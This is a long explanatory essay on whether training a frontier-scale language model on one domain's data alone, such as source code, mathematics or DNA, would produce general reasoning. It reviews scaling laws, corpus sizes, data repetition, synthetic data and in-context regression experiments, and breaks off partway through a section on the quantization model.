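# Would frontier-scale training on one domain's data alone yield general reasoning?

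## The question and its terms

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train the leading models on a broad mixture of web pages, books, scientific papers, source code, and conversation in dozens of languages. The resulting models can work out a rule from a handful of examples and apply it to a case unlike anything in the training data. How much of that ability depends on the breadth of the mixture is an open question. The direct way to answer it would be to train a model on a single kind of data, such as source code, mathematics, or DNA, using as much computing power as a leading general model, and then test it on something else. There is no public record of anyone doing this.

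There are two competing predictions about the outcome. The first, which might be called the scale view, is that predicting a rich sequence very well is so hard that a large model can do it only by learning general methods for finding and applying patterns, and that it matters little whether the patterns come from essays or chromosomes. The second, the coverage view, is that a model learns what its data covers, so more computing power would only improve its model of the same narrow domain, and the narrowness of the data would limit what it could learn.

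Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, compare versions of these positions for in-context learning, the ability to infer a rule from examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) with no change to the model itself. One hypothesis is that human language has special properties, such as parallel structure, that alone foster this ability. The other is that language is just a convenient supply of patterned data, and the ability would appear in any sufficiently structured domain once the model was large enough. These hypotheses match the scale and coverage views only loosely, since someone could deny that language is special and still expect a model to learn only what it has seen. Based on their experiments with DNA models, they lean toward the view that language isn't special. They also grant that both hypotheses could be true,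 if English and genomes share whatever properties matter. In that case the scale view would hold for some domains and fail for others.

General reasoning here means inferring and applying rules on tasks outside the training domain, as distinct from knowing facts about those tasks. Spillover is any ability outside the domain that results from training inside it.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

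Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and works through its data token by token. In English, a token is a word or part of a word; in a DNA model, it is usually a single letter. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. DNA has four letters, so a model that has learned nothing gives each a probability of one quarter, and its loss is 2 bits per letter. A model that always gave the correct letter a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit per letter.

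The question is about pretraining a model from scratch on one domain's data. Post-training is later training of an existing model, either by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. If a general model is post-trained on mathematics, its skill at history or law is no evidence about what a model can learn from mathematics alone, because its earlier training data already covered those subjects.

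Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the fall. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the usual form, which it takes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) says this term reflects how well N parameters can capture the richness of the training corpus, while B/D^β reflects how well the corpus captures the richness of the language. For text, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28, values that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) still treats as typical. With those exponents, ten times the parameters shrinks the A term to about 46% of its previous value, and ten times the data shrinks the B term to about 52%. Both terms therefore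 shrink slowly, and E stays the same in either case.

E is the irreducible loss, the prediction error that remains with unlimited parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported no flattening in its trends at large sizes, but noted that they had to level off eventually because natural language has non-zero entropy. A sentence can continue in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have some error. The paper also conjectured that a large enough training run might extract all the reliable information in its text, after which a bigger model would learn nothing more from it. The value of E depends on the data, so it differs between source code and genomes.

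None of this favours the scale view or the coverage view. L measures prediction on the same kind of data the model trained on. A scaling law for a DNA model describes the prediction of DNA and has no term for English or algebra. The lowest loss that a model trained only on one dataset could reach on a second is a separate quantity, the transfer floor, which takes separate experiments to estimate. A loss figure also does not show how a model achieved it. Two code models with the same loss might differ in how much they rely on memorised idioms and how much on something that would work elsewhere. The scale view in effect assumes that memorised idioms stop being enough as the loss gets close to E.

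### What counts as one domain

A domain corpus is a body of training data from one field or one kind of sequence. Its files can include natural-language material, such as comments, documentation and explanations. A strict corpus is a domain corpus with that material removed, and the four cases below differ a good deal in what would remain.

| Item | Natural language in it | What a strict corpus would keep |
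| --- | --- | --- |
| A repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site | A README file that explains the project, comments between the lines, error messages | The code, in which most names of variables and functions are still English words |
| A mathematics paper on arXiv, the server where researchers post drafts | Nearly everything; the proofs are English prose with formulas in them | Loose formulas, without the argument that connects them |
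| A library of proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each proof step | Comments and descriptions of theorems | Complete proofs, with names such as "add_comm" that abbreviate English |
| A genome | None | All of it |

People draw the boundary of a domain in at least three ways, by subject, by format or by modality, and these boundaries overlap. Mathematics is a subject that includes both arXiv papers and the Lean library, which look nothing alike as sequences of symbols. Source code is a format that covers every subject for which anyone has written software, so a payroll program contains tax rules and a game contains some approximate physics. DNA is a modality, and a corpus of DNA alone can still be highly varied. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a corpus of more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides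 from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes and the viruses that infect bacteria, including organisms that use different genetic codes.

Ordinary code and mathematics corpora contain English, which makes results harder to interpret. GitHub data, for example, includes many tutorials, licence agreements and arguments about design. If a model trained on it does well on a logic puzzle in English, the result counts as spillover only if the code taught the model to reason. The README files may instead have taught it the kind of English reasoning that the puzzle requires. Only a strict corpus, with the English removed, can cleanly separate these two explanations, and even strict code keeps a little English in the names of variables and functions. An arXiv corpus can hardly be strict at all, because the reasoning is in the prose.

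### Facts, language and reasoning

The opposite mistake is to take a failure as proof that a model can't reason. Evo 2, the model that Brixi and colleagues trained on their DNA corpus, could be given an English exam, since Breslow and colleagues mention that it reads its input byte by byte. But letters stood for nucleotides in its training data. The word TAG, for instance, is the sequence that tells a cell to stop building a protein in the standard genetic code. The model would presumably answer an exam question with more DNA, or with noise, and score zero.

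A zero like that has at least three possible causes. The model may lack the facts, such as the capital of France, which no genome contains. It may lack a language in which anyone could ask it the question. Or it may lack the ability to reason. A DNA model certainly lacks both the facts and the language, and lacking either is enough to score zero on an English exam, so the exam can't show whether the model can reason.

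Missing facts can be a problem inside a domain too. Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, out of Evo 2's training data and found that the model then predicted such sequences poorly. The probabilities it assigned to mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked. This is a strong example for the coverage view, but it concerns knowledge of particular sequences and doesn't show whether the model can infer a new rule.

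The lack of a shared language is hard to work around. Breslow and colleagues ruled out standard reasoning tests such as GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, because solving them depends on knowing what the words mean. They also considered translating existing tests into strings of nucleotides, but decided against it because Evo 2 would be working with representations unnatural to it, while a language model would still be working with familiar ones. Even a puzzle about letter sequences presupposes that the solver knows the alphabet. Instead, they used hidden rules on strings of eight bits, with one randomly chosen nucleotide standing for 0 and another for 1. If the rule is "shift everything one place to the right and fill the gap with a zero", then 01010000 becomes 00101000, and with A for 0 and C for 1 the model sees ACACAAAA followed by AACACAAA. After some number of such pairs,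 it gets a new string and has to produce the answer. The task requires no outside facts, and the model has to work out what is being asked from the examples. Evo 2's accuracy rose with the number of examples.

The same experiment shows that an unfamiliar format can make a model seem unable to do a task it can do. Breslow and colleagues also tested Qwen3, a family of general language models, with random digits in place of nucleotides. When the hidden rule was to copy the input, the 14-billion-parameter version got it right in one trial out of eight after 128 examples. Yet Qwen3 models copy without difficulty when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

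Bit-string puzzles are small, so success on them shows that a model can infer short rules, not that it can follow a long argument. To test for more, a researcher has to explain a more complicated task, and a model trained strictly on DNA has no language for understanding the explanation. The researcher could teach it English afterwards, but English would be a second domain, and it would again be unclear which data produced any reasoning. Models trained on code or mathematics are easier to question because their corpora already contain English, but that English also makes it harder to attribute their reasoning to code or mathematics alone.

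### How far anyone has got

The largest one-domain training run with a published compute figure appears to be Evo 2. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Breslow and colleagues estimate that this took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (6ND).

Frontier scale means the training compute of the largest current general models. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 220 times as many as Evo 2. Epoch AI warns that this estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The estimate is also old for this field. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it in September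 2025 and noted that developers often keep such figures to themselves. The true gap between Evo 2 and the frontier is probably wider by now.

No training run of 2026 seems to have narrowed the gap. In January Basecamp Research, a biotechnology company, announced EDEN, a family of models trained on DNA from more than a million newly discovered species. The company gives 1.95 × 10²⁴ operations for the largest, slightly below Evo 2. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, the technical paper on EDEN, reports 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens, from which the 6ND rule would give about 1.6 × 10²⁴, so the second digit of any of these numbers is unreliable. Basecamp Research also calls EDEN comparable in scale to "GPT-4 class" models, which is generous, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative's background note puts leading general models above 10²⁵ operations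 since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Among protein models, AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* lists 2.37 × 10²³ operations for the model of that name, about a tenth of Evo 2. In March 2026 EFE's *Evo 2, un nuevo modelo de IA*, a news report on the model's publication in *Nature*, still described Evo 2 as the largest AI model in biology. A company could have trained a larger model on code alone without announcing it.

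On current trends, the compute gap between biological and general models won't close quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the top protein and nucleotide models has lately grown about 3.7-fold a year (range 2.0 to 6.0), compared with about fivefold for frontier language models. At 3.7-fold a year, biological models would need a little over four years, starting from Evo 2, to reach Grok 4's level, and by then general models would be using even more compute.

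Such a run would need more data as well as more money and chips. According to *Fast and Simplex*, the best use of a growing compute budget is to increase parameters and data each roughly with the square root of compute. Scaling up Evo 2's compute 220 times would then take about 15 times its data, or roughly 140 trillion nucleotides.

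## Whether one domain holds enough data

The estimate of 140 trillion nucleotides keeps Evo 2's own ratio of data to model size, about 230 tokens for each parameter. The usual ratio for text is far lower. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, work with about 20 tokens per parameter, following Hoffmann and colleagues. Together with the 6ND rule for compute C, that ratio fixes the size of a frontier run:

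C = 6ND and D = 20N, so C = 120N² and N = √(C/120)

For C = 5 × 10²⁶ operations, N is about 2 trillion parameters and D is about 41 trillion tokens. This split gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. A developer with less data can still train a model with the same compute, but its loss will be higher.

### How large the corpora are

The Stack is a series of open datasets of source code. Hugging Face built the third version from a crawl of GitHub that ended in August 2025. That version's training set has about nine times as many tokens as the second's. Part of that growth is due to a bug that made the second version discard more files than its makers intended, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news item on the release.

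Figures for the second version also differ in what they count. Hugging Face gives 550 billion tokens for the code, while *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember* (2025) gives about 900 billion for the whole package, which includes GitHub discussions, documentation and other natural-language text. The third version leaves out that additional text, so it is closer to a strict corpus, though its files still contain English comments.

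*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses MegaMath-Web-Pro, a dataset of mathematical text. The DNA figure in the table comes from Brixi and colleagues and is for OpenGenome2, Evo 2's corpus.

| Corpus | Domain | Tokens | Share of 41 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Stack v1 | Code | 200 billion | 0.5% |
| The Stack v2, code only | Code | 550 billion | 1.3% |
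| The Stack v2, whole package | Code and related text | 900 billion | 2.2% |
| The Stack v3 | Code | 4.9 trillion | 12% |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | Mathematical text | 73 billion | 0.2% |
| OpenGenome2 | DNA | 8.8 trillion | 21% |

Even if all available mathematical text amounted to ten times MegaMath-Web-Pro, it would cover less than 2% of the target. Human-written formal proofs are almost certainly scarcer. Most public Lean libraries are on GitHub, so The Stack v3 presumably already includes them as a tiny fraction of its 4.9 trillion tokens. The DNA row is less favorable than it looks because each token is a single letter carrying at most 2 bits, whereas a token in The Stack v3 covers about three characters of code.

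More code exists than the training set holds. The full crawl is 113.7 terabytes, and the training set is 15.9. At the same number of bytes per token, the full crawl would be about 35 trillion tokens, not far short of a frontier run. Duplicates seem to explain little of the difference, since Hugging Face lists 99.3 terabytes after deduplication. Most of the reduction comes from filters that drop auto-generated files and blobs of encoded data, and that cap the amount of XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript. Even the full crawl excludes files under restrictive licences, according to its Hugging Face page, *The Stack v3*. Shape of Code's blog post *Obtaining source code for training LLMs* (2024) gives a much lower estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens for the world's source code, and describes that figure as probably too high. Whether there is enough code depends heavily on how much markup and machine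 output counts as code.

### What repeated data is worth

A developer who runs short can train on the same data more than once. Each full pass is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models on English web text to find out what the extra passes are worth. They assume that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and after some approximation this gives

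D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is epochs minus one. D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh data that would have improved the model equally. R\* is a constant, 15.39, fitted to 182 of the paper's training runs.

While R is much smaller than R\*, D′ stays close to U(1 + R), so a repeated token counts for almost as much as a new one. Four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh data. In a direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion. As R grows very large, the exponential approaches zero and D′ levels off at U(1 + R\*), or 16.39 times the unique tokens. The 0.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v2 package can therefore never be worth more than about 14.8 trillion fresh ones, a little over a third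 of what a frontier run would use. Developers have so far stayed well below that ceiling. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, trained their models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, or four to five passes.

With The Stack v3 the sum works out. About 11 passes, or 54 trillion tokens processed, would be worth 41 trillion fresh tokens.

Excess parameters lose value in the same way. A corpus supports roughly one parameter for every 20 unique tokens, and the formula discounts parameters beyond that with a lower constant, 5.31. On 0.9 trillion tokens, no model could have an effective size above about 290 billion parameters. On The Stack v3, a model with 2 trillion parameters would have an effective size of about 1.2 trillion.

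The constant 15.39 is much less solid than it looks. All of the models had fewer than 9 billion parameters, and they trained on English and not on code. When Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a version of the formula in which only data loses value, and excess parameters don't, R\* fell to 2.9 while the fit got only slightly worse (R² of 0.74 instead of 0.78). *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports 4.4 for ordinary models and about 6.9 for sparse ones, in which half the weights are zero. The lower value changes the picture:

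| Corpus | Unique tokens | Most it can be worth, R\* = 15.39 | Most it can be worth, R\* = 4.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Stack v2, whole package | 0.9 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
| The Stack v3 | 4.9 trillion | 80 trillion | 26 trillion |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 0.073 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| OpenGenome2 | 8.8 trillion | 144 trillion | 48 trillion |

At 4.4, no amount of repetition would make The Stack v3 worth 41 trillion tokens. Mathematical text falls far short either way.

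Kim and colleagues have a more basic objection to the formula. In their experiments on 200 million tokens of web text, the loss rose after many epochs instead of levelling off, because the models had started to memorise their data. The formula can't represent that rise. (Muennighoff and colleagues knew of such runs and removed these outliers before fitting.) Kim and colleagues countered the memorisation with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter towards zero during training. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the customary one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the loss further.

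They estimate that the best loss obtainable from the 200 million tokens is 3.75 with the tuned standard method, 3.43 with the stronger weight decay, and 3.17 with an ensemble that has no limit on the number or size of its models. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach 3.17. It would need 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble they actually trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The standard method already repeats its data, so these gains are in addition to any from repetition.

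If a factor of five held for The Stack v3, code would no longer be short of data, even with the lower R\*. But the experiments stop at 1.6 billion tokens, and The Stack v3 is about three thousand times larger. Kim and colleagues expect the advantage to persist because the loss falls with data at nearly the same rate under all their methods, though they acknowledge that these fits are noisy. Changing the type of model may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, outperform next-token predictors when data is limited.

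The usual remedy for a data shortage is to add data from another domain. Muennighoff and colleagues filled half of an English training budget with Python without hurting performance on language tasks. A one-domain run can't do this, but it can add a different kind of data from within its domain. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models either on 64 billion tokens of one programming language twice, or on those tokens once plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages, adding a second language lowered the loss on the first more than repetition did. Python was the exception, and usually did slightly better with repetition.

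### Whether code takes more data than text

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from text. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted a scaling law to 117 models trained on code alone:

L = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

The exponent on D is much smaller than that on N, so the data term shrinks more slowly. As the compute budget grows, an increasing share of it should therefore go to data. At 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, 150 tokens per parameter gave a loss of 0.2538, compared with 0.2568 at 20 tokens and 0.2585 at 424. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the repetitiveness of code. Code follows a limited set of patterns that a model learns early, after which the model must see many more tokens to find a program that does something new. Yang and colleagues also found, in more than a thousand runs, that code models gained more from extra data than from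 extra parameters.

Extended to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the law gives a model of only about 165 billion parameters and about 500 trillion tokens of code, a hundred times as many as The Stack v3 contains. That budget is almost 100,000 times larger than the biggest one tested, so the token estimate is at most a rough indication that 41 trillion is too low for code.

In the test, missing the ideal ratio raised the loss only slightly. The run at 20 tokens per parameter used 37% as much data as the run at 150, and its loss was 1.2% higher. By the same law, a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on one pass through The Stack v3 would reach a loss of about 0.232, while the ideal run with 500 trillion tokens would reach 0.224. That difference is small for someone who wants a good code model, but it may be large for the scale view, in which general methods should appear close to the irreducible loss.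 The first model would be about two and a half times as far above that limit as the ideal run. Luo and colleagues prefer a more flexible formula, which predicted their large test runs better, and in that formula the irreducible loss of code is zero. While two reasonable fits disagree about where the limit is, nobody can say how close a model is to it.

### Data that a computer can generate and check

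In code and formal mathematics, computers can make up for a shortage of data by generating new examples and checking them. They can run a program and record what it does, or check a proof with Lean, so the supply of correct examples can grow for as long as someone pays for the computing. Computers can't check an invented genome in the same way, because finding out whether an organism could live with it takes a laboratory.

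If a general language model writes the programs and proofs, it can pass on what it learned from the rest of the web, and nobody could then attribute spillover to the domain. This has already happened to some extent, since *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that a 2025 crawl of GitHub contains a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped write. A clean experiment would have to use code written before coding assistants existed, and its generator would have to be either a fixed procedure, such as one that assembles random programs, or a model trained only on the domain.

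Kim and colleagues tried that last kind of generator on web text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, sampled new text from it, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and sampled text together. The second model did better than the first and roughly matched the loss they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size. This is surprising because the sampled text contains only what the first model had learned from the original data. They favour an explanation from earlier theoretical work, that the second model acts somewhat like an ensemble of the two. Mixing in the real data was crucial, since other researchers had found that models can get worse when they train on model output.

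So a corpus can yield more than a single model learns from it in ordinary training. This helps when data is scarce, but it's hard to see how such a procedure could teach a model a subject missing from the original corpus.

### More tokens and more structure

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that a model can learn from data generated by a program, even though classical information theory seems to rule this out. In the classical theory, a short program and a million lines of its output contain essentially the same information, because the output follows from the program and its input. According to the paper, this holds only for an observer with unlimited computing power. A real model can't work out all the consequences of a rule, so it can learn something by seeing them. The paper's examples are AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from only the rules and a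 learning procedure, and cellular automata, grids of cells whose simple rules produce complicated patterns.

Its measure of what such a limited observer can learn is epiplexity. Among all models that run within a given limit on computing, one gives the shortest total description of the data:

description length = size of the model + bits needed to encode the data using the model

Epiplexity is the first term for that best model, the structure it had to store. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable within the limit. A file of random passwords has plenty of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern for a model to store. A file that repeats one line has little of either. The steps of a complicated algorithm can have high epiplexity, because predicting them requires knowing how distant parts depend on each other. The area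 between the training loss curve and its final value gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. The area is large if the loss starts high and falls slowly, which means the model had a lot to learn.

Token counts can therefore mislead. Putting the discarded files back into The Stack v3 would get a developer most of the way to 41 trillion tokens, but many of those files are bulk data or the output of other programs and may add little epiplexity for their size. Conversely, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that reordering the same data can raise epiplexity and improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though the training loss gets worse. This result counts against the idea that a lower loss always means more general ability.

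High epiplexity still doesn't show that the structure a model learns is useful outside the domain. The paper describes epiplexity as a measure of information and explicitly says that it doesn't guarantee generalisation. A model might store a lot of structure about compilers that helps with nothing else.

Whether generated data widens a domain or only deepens it depends on the generator. Automatic checking doesn't help, because it tests whether data is correct, not whether it is new. Someone could fill 41 trillion tokens with sums like 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and Lean would verify them all. A model trained on GitHub will mostly generate data similar to what is already there. Random programs cover a wider range in principle, but most would probably crash or do something trivial. In formal mathematics, a good generator could produce longer chains of reasoning than any human has written. Training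 on these might well teach a model to sustain a long argument, though they would all be about mathematical objects.

Code is unusual because a program can simulate anything computable. Someone could write simulators of planetary orbits, auctions and epidemics, and train a model on the programs and their output. All the data would be code or its output, yet it would cover a far wider range of subjects than GitHub does. But the programmer would choose the subjects, and the rules for the orbits would come from physics. The corpus would be a single domain in format only, so any success at general reasoning would be weak evidence that narrow data is enough.

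## How varied training data must be for general rules to be learned

A corpus could be large enough for a frontier run and still be too uniform to teach general methods. On the scale view, a model would learn general methods anyway. This view assumes that a model must represent the processes that produced its data to predict that data very well, that those processes involve computations other domains also need, and that the model will learn these computations instead of shortcuts that work only inside the domain. If any of these assumptions is false for a given domain, a very low loss there is not evidence of reasoning elsewhere.

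### From prediction to reasoning

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands the reality that produced that token. Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that has to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, so a table of answers would be far larger than a procedure for adding.

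A model needs to learn only the parts of the underlying process that affect the next token. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (Beren, 2025) points out that a perfect predictor of text would continue a prompt with whatever a person would probably have written, which may be wrong. It therefore rejects some people's hope that a good enough predictor would complete "The solution to alignment is:" with a real solution. Sutskever's answer to this problem was to ask the model what a person of great insight would do, which it would extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. That may work, but it assumes that the model can go beyond its data, which is the question here.

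No developer can afford to train a model that predicts perfectly. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* grants that perfect prediction would require intelligence, but objects that this doesn't tell anyone when a model will get close enough. Enthusiasts respond that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nobody can point to a similar pair of one-domain models at frontier scale. *The Smoothness Hypothesis* (Erik, 2026) goes further and claims that a model trained on the equations of dynamical systems predicts the next token well but learns nothing deeper about the systems. This is a preliminary working paper, so it only hints that, outside language, a model can predict well without understanding.

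The claim about shared computations is easy to doubt for a domain like DNA, because the processes that produce genomes, mutation and selection, don't look much like weighing the testimony of two witnesses. But the sharing may happen at a lower level, in operations such as copying, counting and looking up an earlier item. Many language models contain induction heads, small circuits that complete a pattern by copying what followed it earlier, and copying is the same operation in any alphabet. Evo 2's success at inferring rules on bit strings is consistent with this. A model would still have to combine many such operations to weigh testimony.

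Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the main argument that training will find general computations. A large network contains many possible sub-models, some that memorise and others that compute. A memorising sub-model does well early, because a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. As the number of examples increases, the memorising sub-model has to grow while the procedure stays the same size, so the procedure eventually becomes the simplest sub-model that fits the data.

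Gwern concedes that "neural nets are lazy" and settle for shortcuts if the data isn't varied enough. In the video games Procgen and CoinRun, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at other levels, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never played. Gwern's hypothesis is about diverse experience at enormous scale, so applying it to a single domain goes beyond what Gwern claims.

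### Learning regression from a prompt

To find out how much variety is enough, researchers need data in which they can count the tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on linear regression alone.

Raventós and colleagues trained networks on tasks that are each defined by a hidden list of eight weights, w. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and the answer y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 inputs and answers that share the same weights, and the network has to predict each answer from the pairs before it. With one weight instead of eight, this would be estimating the slope of a line from a few noisy points. The researchers varied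 M, the number of different weight lists in the training data, and tested the networks on new lists.

They compared the networks with two formulas for estimating the weights. The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE) assumes that the M training tasks are the only ones that exist:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

It takes a weighted average of the known tasks, and a task counts for more the better it fits the pairs in the prompt. If the true weights are new, the estimate ends up near whichever known tasks happen to fit. Ridge regression assumes instead that the weights could be anything, with moderate values more likely than extreme ones:

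ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs in the prompt, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. This formula does not depend on the training tasks, and it is the best possible method for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like dMMSE, performing excellently on tasks it had seen and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, the general method. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the network more prompts for each task without adding tasks. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra prompts pushed the network towards dMMSE, and above it, towards ridge regression. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long didn't change it.

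This result is a problem for the scale view, according to which general methods appear as the loss approaches its minimum. Here dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss, so a network can learn the general method, ridge regression, only if its loss stays above that minimum. In the smaller network, runs with too few tasks came closer to ridge regression early in training and then drifted away, so more computing power removed some of the network's generality.

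Other results are more favourable. The threshold only about doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. A network can therefore learn a rule for the whole space from a tiny sample of it. Weight decay, which Kim and colleagues used against memorisation, also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold.

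The M tasks in that experiment came from all over the space of possible tasks, whereas a domain corpus covers only one part of its space. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each list of ten weights as a point on a sphere. They trained networks on tasks drawn only from a cap around one pole, then tested them on the rest of the sphere. Networks trained on a narrow cap did well inside it but failed outside it. Once the cap extended about 120° from the pole, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy answers, the cap had to extend about 135°.

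The number of tasks still mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks at different angles. Networks trained on a few widely spread tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks learned a rule that worked only inside the cap, while those trained on many widely spread tasks learned a rule that worked everywhere. The transition occurred at about 120° in networks with two, three and ten layers.

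A network can master tasks from a region it never saw, which is encouraging for the scale view, but the unseen region was small. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and one of 135° covers more than 99%. Surface area doesn't fully explain where the transition falls, since it stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%. Caps of both sizes include some pairs of tasks that are exact opposites. A corpus of one kind of program would be more like a narrow cap. Networks trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface in ten dimensions, showed some ability outside it but were far from learning the full rule.

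In all these tests, the new tasks had the same form as the old ones and differed only in their weights. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested tasks with a new form. They trained a network with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion prompts, half from straight lines and half from waves. Given a few points, it identified which family they came from and continued the curve well. When the points came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one of the two dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially. In the erratic cases, a network trained only on lines still predicted the line of best fit. The network trained on both families also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual range in its data.

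This failure matters for the idea that a model can build general reasoning out of simple shared operations, because a person who understood lines and waves could probably handle a sum of the two. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on any built-in tendency to generalise. Goddard and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how the test data differ from the training data. They cite another study in which transformers failed even on linear tasks when the new weights were at right angles to all the training weights.

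More varied training data can even make a model generalize worse. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on regression. More distinct training tasks lower the error when training and test tasks vary in the same directions, but can raise it when the two are badly matched. Their measure of this match also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed on regression. By analogy, adding more kinds of code to a code corpus might make a model worse at tasks very unlike code.

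### How far regression carries over

None of these numbers can be applied to real corpora. In regression, a task is a list of weights, so the tasks can be counted. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, describes next-word prediction as learning millions of tasks at once, and his example shows how much these tasks vary. In a sentence about whom Joe Biden married, predicting one word requires knowledge of the world, predicting the next requires knowing where a comma goes, and another word may be impossible to predict. Nobody knows how many tasks of this kind GitHub contains, or how to measure the angle between two of them, so asking whether The Stack v3 is above a threshold of 2¹⁴ is meaningless.

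The networks were also tiny, and they took lists of real numbers as input instead of tokens. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat part of their experiment with tokens, but could barely get the loss to fall. Both their paper and the one by Raventós and colleagues leave open how the findings apply to language.

The regression experiments show that training on next-item prediction can produce a rule that works on tasks absent from the data, and that it can also fail to do so however much data there is. They don't show which would happen with a corpus of code, but they do give a reason to doubt that more tokens of the same kind will eventually have the same effect as more variety.

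### Skills that a domain rarely uses

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues applies to real corpora more directly, because it needs only the frequency with which each skill is useful, not a count of tasks or a distance between them. It assumes that a model's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. A unit might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. Training picks up the most useful units first. If k is a unit's rank in order of usefulness, the share of tokens that it helps to predict follows a power law:

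pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

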